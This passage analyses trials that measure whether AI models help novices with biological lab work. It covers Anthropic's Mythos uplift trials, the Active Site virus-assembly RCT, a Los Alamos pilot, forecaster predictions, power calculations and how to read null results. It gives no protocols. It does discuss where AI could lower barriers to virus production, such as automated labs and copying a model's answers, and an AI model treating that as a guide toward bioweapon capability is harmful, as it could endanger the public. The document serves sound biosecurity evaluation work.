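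Mythos Preview greatly improved the biologists' marks, but nobody produced a complete protocol, and all but two of the protocols had at least four critical failures. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable, and the model fell well short of that. A reader who worries about partial progress could reasonably set a different standard.

In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write plans for a biological catastrophe. Outside experts judged that none of the plans was both greatly improved by the AI and likely to succeed. Anthropic calls this an uplift trial, but it had no comparison group. All ten participants had the model, so the experts had to guess what the biologists would have written without it.

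Anthropic concluded that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, did not cross the company's threshold for helping to make novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers who already have good resources.

A developer has reasons to find less uplift than there is, since a high result may delay a release, require expensive safeguards or lead to regulation. But a high result can also help the company by advertising a powerful model, making the company look honest about risks, and supporting rules that smaller competitors may struggle to meet. Either motive can affect the result without anyone falsifying data, through ordinary choices about how to run and analyze the test. Removing the model's safeguards and training the participants will tend to raise measured uplift, while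 short deadlines and strict statistical corrections make uplift harder to detect.

Walsh warns that a perceived conflict of interest will remain as long as companies fund their own studies. He notes that outside researchers often lack access to unreleased models or to versions without safeguards. A reasonable compromise would be for companies to provide the model and outsiders to choose the tasks, graders and threshold before anyone sees the results.

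### When the AI does better alone

On most of the tests Zhang and colleagues used, the best model working alone beat novices with AI help. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, the best model scored 60.5% and the assisted novices 42.2%. Choosing the best of several models after seeing the scores overstates the models' advantage a little, but hardly enough to explain a gap of 18 points.

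Novices may have done worse because they could not tell good answers from bad ones. About half said they were unsure which model to trust when the models disagreed. They were also overconfident. When people with AI said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without AI. In Anthropic's trial, even biologists with PhDs did not measurably improve on the model's results. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical failures alone and 4.3 with a biologist, a difference far too small to be meaningful with so few protocols.

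A trial of human uplift can understate the danger. Suppose novices score 10% with the internet and 25% with AI, while the AI alone scores 50%. The trial would show a gain of 15 percentage points, but a novice who simply copied the AI's answers would gain 40. Attackers could learn to do this, and the gain would then rise without any improvement in the model. Safety tests should report the AI's own score alongside the scores of the people using it.

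A model's score on a written biology test can also overstate the danger, because someone must still do the lab work. *From Protocol to Pipette* suggests that a novice could have AI design the protocol and leave that work to trained staff or an automated laboratory. If so, the score would overstate the danger less.

Computer attacks have no such physical stage. If a model could break into a company's network by itself, a novice could leave the whole attack to it. A trial that measured how much the model improves the novice's own hacking would then miss most of the danger.

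## Laboratory trials and how to read a null result

Few trials have tested novices in a real laboratory. In the largest, run in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site tested whether AI helps novices with the practical steps of making a virus. On the main outcome, people with AI did no better than people with only the internet. Researchers disagree about how reassuring this result is.

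### The Active Site trial

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied biological subjects. They worked in the laboratory four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. Their five tasks together resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the materials were low-risk and the virus was harmless.

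One trial randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were assigned to a group. In the laboratory, they received goals and a list of supplies, including some irrelevant ones, but no instructions.

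The researchers registered the main outcome before the trial began. It was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
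| Assembling pieces of DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant.

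The best evidence that AI helped comes from the cell-growing task, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who came to nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 62% without, a statistically significant difference. But excluding people who stopped coming weakens the randomized comparison, and with several tasks tested, one may well reach significance by chance.

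Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the AI group than in the other group. This is weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the early ones. In a statistical model, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

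### An estimate chosen after the fact

Because so few people finished, the researchers later combined all five tasks in one model. They used it to estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The interval for the main outcome happens to have the same upper limit.) They estimated an 86% probability that AI helps at all.

An analysis chosen after seeing the data is weaker evidence, because researchers can try several and favor the one with the most interesting result, even without meaning to. If AI had no effect and they ran five independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 23%. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the risk is usually lower, but readers can't tell by how much.

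Hong and colleagues sensibly labelled the analysis as unplanned, chose the statistical model that best predicted data it had not seen, and showed that other models gave similar pooled estimates. Their estimate of 1.42 depends on the assumption that how much AI helps with one task is evidence of how much it helps with another. That is doubtful if AI is good at explaining how to grow cells and bad at choosing DNA. The estimate is a reasonable best guess, but its interval includes no effect.

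### What four and five successes can rule out

If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, the interval for the main outcome allows a rate with AI from 1.6% to 17%, so AI could have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants can swing the result. With one more success in the AI group and one fewer in the group without AI, the risk ratio would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79.

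A trial's **statistical power** is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. If AI had that effect, nearly two out of three such trials would miss it.

They had planned for a much larger effect. Pilot work suggested that 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. An approximate formula gives the number of people needed in each group, where *p* is the success rate without AI and *q* the rate with it:

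people per group = 8.56 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*q* − *p*)²

The factor of 8.56 gives 90% power with a test for gains only, as the researchers planned. For a rise from 6% to 12%, the sum in brackets is 0.0564 + 0.1056 = 0.162. Dividing by 0.06² gives 45, and multiplying by 8.56 gives 385 participants per group.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
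| 18.8% | 40.4% | 72 |
| 12% | 27% | 115 |
| 6% | 12% | 385 |
| 6% | 9% | 1,315 |

To detect a doubling from 6%, the trial would have needed about 770 people, five times as many as it had. With the more common standard of 80% power and a test for losses as well as gains, it would still have needed about 700.

Showing that AI makes almost no difference is just as hard. Even if exactly 6% of each group succeeded, each group would need about 480 people to narrow the 95% confidence interval for the difference to plus or minus 3 percentage points.

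The trial is more informative about the success rate itself. Four of the 77 people succeeded, which gives an interval of about 2% to 13%. So it is unlikely that a quarter of such novices could complete the core tasks in eight weeks with mid-2025 AI, even in a fully equipped laboratory.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a smaller trial that found a difference in the other direction. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a task that takes about three days. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with AI and one without it succeeded on their first attempt.

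If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which could hide some of what AI added. The paper reports that, after a second attempt, there were four successes with AI and three without. But it also says the group without AI had one success at each attempt, which makes two.

The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. An earlier version of ChatGPT, which could take video and speech, kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. The version in the trial seemed to have stopped doing this, but its long answers slowed people down.

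### What forecasters expected

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) to predict the Active Site results before they came out.

| | Success with internet only | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
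| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work and were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners. But the groups were so small that the ranking is uncertain.

All these forecasts were too high for the AI group, since even 16% lies above its interval of 2% to 13%. But the median forecast also implied that AI would multiply success by 2.25, which the trial can't rule out. For a reader who expected 2.25, with a prior SD of 0.5 on the log scale, the shrinkage formula lowers the estimate to about 1.5, with a range from 0.7 to 3.2. That reader has good reason to expect less help from AI than before, but not to expect none.

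The forecasters also changed their views only a little. They had estimated the chance that in 2028 humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

Parry and colleagues also asked about an imaginary repeat of the trial in 2026. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median forecaster would put the risk of such an outbreak at 0.7%. But the forecasters predicted only 7% success with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Superforecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI models improve, but here they overestimated how much the models would help people, so it is hard to guess whether these newer forecasts are too high or too low.

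### Was hands-on skill the obstacle?

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by doing or watching. Chatbots can describe how healthy cells look, but a beginner still has to recognise them. Several of the trial's findings fit this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. People with AI found it less helpful in the eighth week than in the second, and those who used it more were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

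*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares this trial with the 4.16-fold gain that Zhang and colleagues found on written tasks, and suggests that AI may help much more with digital work than with physical work. The two results conflict less than they seem to. The Active Site result is about 0.8 when expressed as an odds ratio, like the 4.16, with an interval from roughly 0.2 to 3.0. That slightly overlaps the interval for the written tasks, which starts at 2.63. The studies also used different people and tasks, so the gap may not come only from the move to a laboratory.

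Bad advice was part of the problem too. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's chat logs and notebooks for the DNA task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* The first stage of that task is to choose the right pieces on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that most had failed in the lab work.

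But many of the 56 requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 29 people had a combination and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the bench may have been as high as 12 out of 29 (41%), rather than 12 out of 56 (21%). The 41% probably overestimates how well the rest of the group would have done, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Still, a lack of hands-on skill can't explain failures that happened before the practical work began.

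Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and coped better with badly written questions. They expect that newer trials could find more uplift. But newer models are far from reliable. On *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of planning DNA work from start to finish, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 30.6%. Its plans often failed because of errors that an experienced biologist would routinely check for but a novice might not notice.

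*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. The trial gives this claim some support, because more than half of the people without AI learned to grow human cells, which beginners traditionally learn from a mentor. But only about one in fifteen of that group managed all three core tasks, so inexperience was still a considerable obstacle.

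### Novices or trained people?

The trial also can't show what AI does for people who already have some training. They know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so they may benefit from a new model well before novices do. Past attackers have often had such training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons, had members with advanced science degrees, and US investigators blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on an army biodefence researcher. On this view, a company would act too late if it waited for novices to succeed in a trial.

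The usual reply is that novices far outnumber trained biologists. If one person in a million would attempt an attack, a country of 100 million people with 100,000 trained biologists would have about 100 untrained attackers and, on average, 0.1 trained ones. The trained biologists would be the greater danger only if each were more than 1,000 times as likely to succeed, which is quite possible for a task that novices almost never complete. If AI raised novices' success rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100, novices would be the greater danger.

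Which group matters more therefore depends on how hard the whole attack is, which no trial can test directly. Trained people are also harder to study because they are difficult to recruit and vary widely in skill. Researchers could reduce the effect of that variation by having each person do similar tasks with and without AI.

### Running such trials again

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that AI companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too little time for a trial like this. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. He suggests running a separate series of trials, perhaps every six months, to check whether the quicker tests done at each release can be trusted. This would work only where a company can still tighten a model's safeguards afterwards, which it can't do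 once people have downloaded the model.

He thinks the main shortage is skilled staff. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than his figure of $2.9 million for the written test LAB-Bench, but it took four people more than a year. Trials with expert teams will be harder to design, so he wants pilots to start now.

Righetti also warns that a trial may overstate or understate what AI can do in the real world. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, so they may have missed some of the available help. But people who uploaded more pictures were no more successful at growing cells. Finally, he advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because good ones take months to develop.

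No one seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models yet. Some newer work instead reduces how much lab work people must do themselves. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments. People still prepared the chemicals and dealt with some of the breakdowns, and the demonstrations involved no living cells. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 includes a test of laboratory work, but the laboratory was simulated (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). Neither project measured how much AI helps a novice.

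### The seven questions, put to a null result

A finding that AI doesn't help deserves the same scrutiny as a large positive claim.

| Question | Answer for the Active Site trial |
|---|---|
| What was the raw result? | 4 of 77 people succeeded with AI, and 5 of 76 without |
| What did the comparison group have? | The same hours and laboratory supplies, and the internet with AI blocked. Four people reported occasional use of AI |
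| Who wrote the test? | The researchers, but blinded staff judged physical samples. So few people passed that moderate help would hardly show |
| How large was the study? | Far too small for its main outcome, though registration makes hidden results unlikely |
| Who declined or dropped out? | 12 people without AI and 13 with it missed too many sessions, and the main analysis kept them all |
| Was there a later test, or one without AI? | No, but an attacker could keep using the AI |
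| Which model, and when? | Models from mid-2025, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 added in August |

The trial handles the comparison and drop-out well, where many tutoring trials are weak. Its main funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body backed by AI companies that may prefer to find little uplift. The forum was consulted on the design but had no authority over it, and blind grading left little room for influence. The researchers lowered the pass mark for the virus task after the trial ended but before they knew who had used AI.

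The trial's serious weaknesses are its small size and its age. If it had found nine successes with AI and four without, the interval for the ratio would have run from about 0.7 to 7, and a careful reader would have rejected the alarming headline "AI doubles novices' success at making viruses." The same reader should reject "AI does not help novices make viruses" when the counts are four and five.

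Eight weeks may also have been too short. The AI group was further through most of the steps when time ran out, and a determined attacker could carry on for longer. But the trial supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to find.

### What a cautious decision-maker can infer

Someone deciding on safeguards can conclude that mid-2025 AI did not make this work easy for novices, which counts against any policy that assumed most beginners with a chatbot could already do it. But the interval for the difference in success rates runs from 10 percentage points lower with AI to 7 points higher. At the top of that range, AI would add seven successes per 100 novices with the same laboratory, materials and time.

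The evidence on partial progress suggests that AI more likely than not gives some help. Because missing a real danger could do so much harm, this evidence is enough to justify filters on dangerous requests and plans for stricter filters, but not a step as drastic as withdrawing a model.

A company or regulator should also decide before the next trial what result would make it act. METR's post gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of larger uplift. To have a 90% chance of detecting that gain if 6% of the comparison group succeeded, a trial would need about 85 people in each group, not many more than Active Site had. A regulator worried about a gain of 6 points would have to pay for the larger trial or accept that another null result would not rule out that gain.
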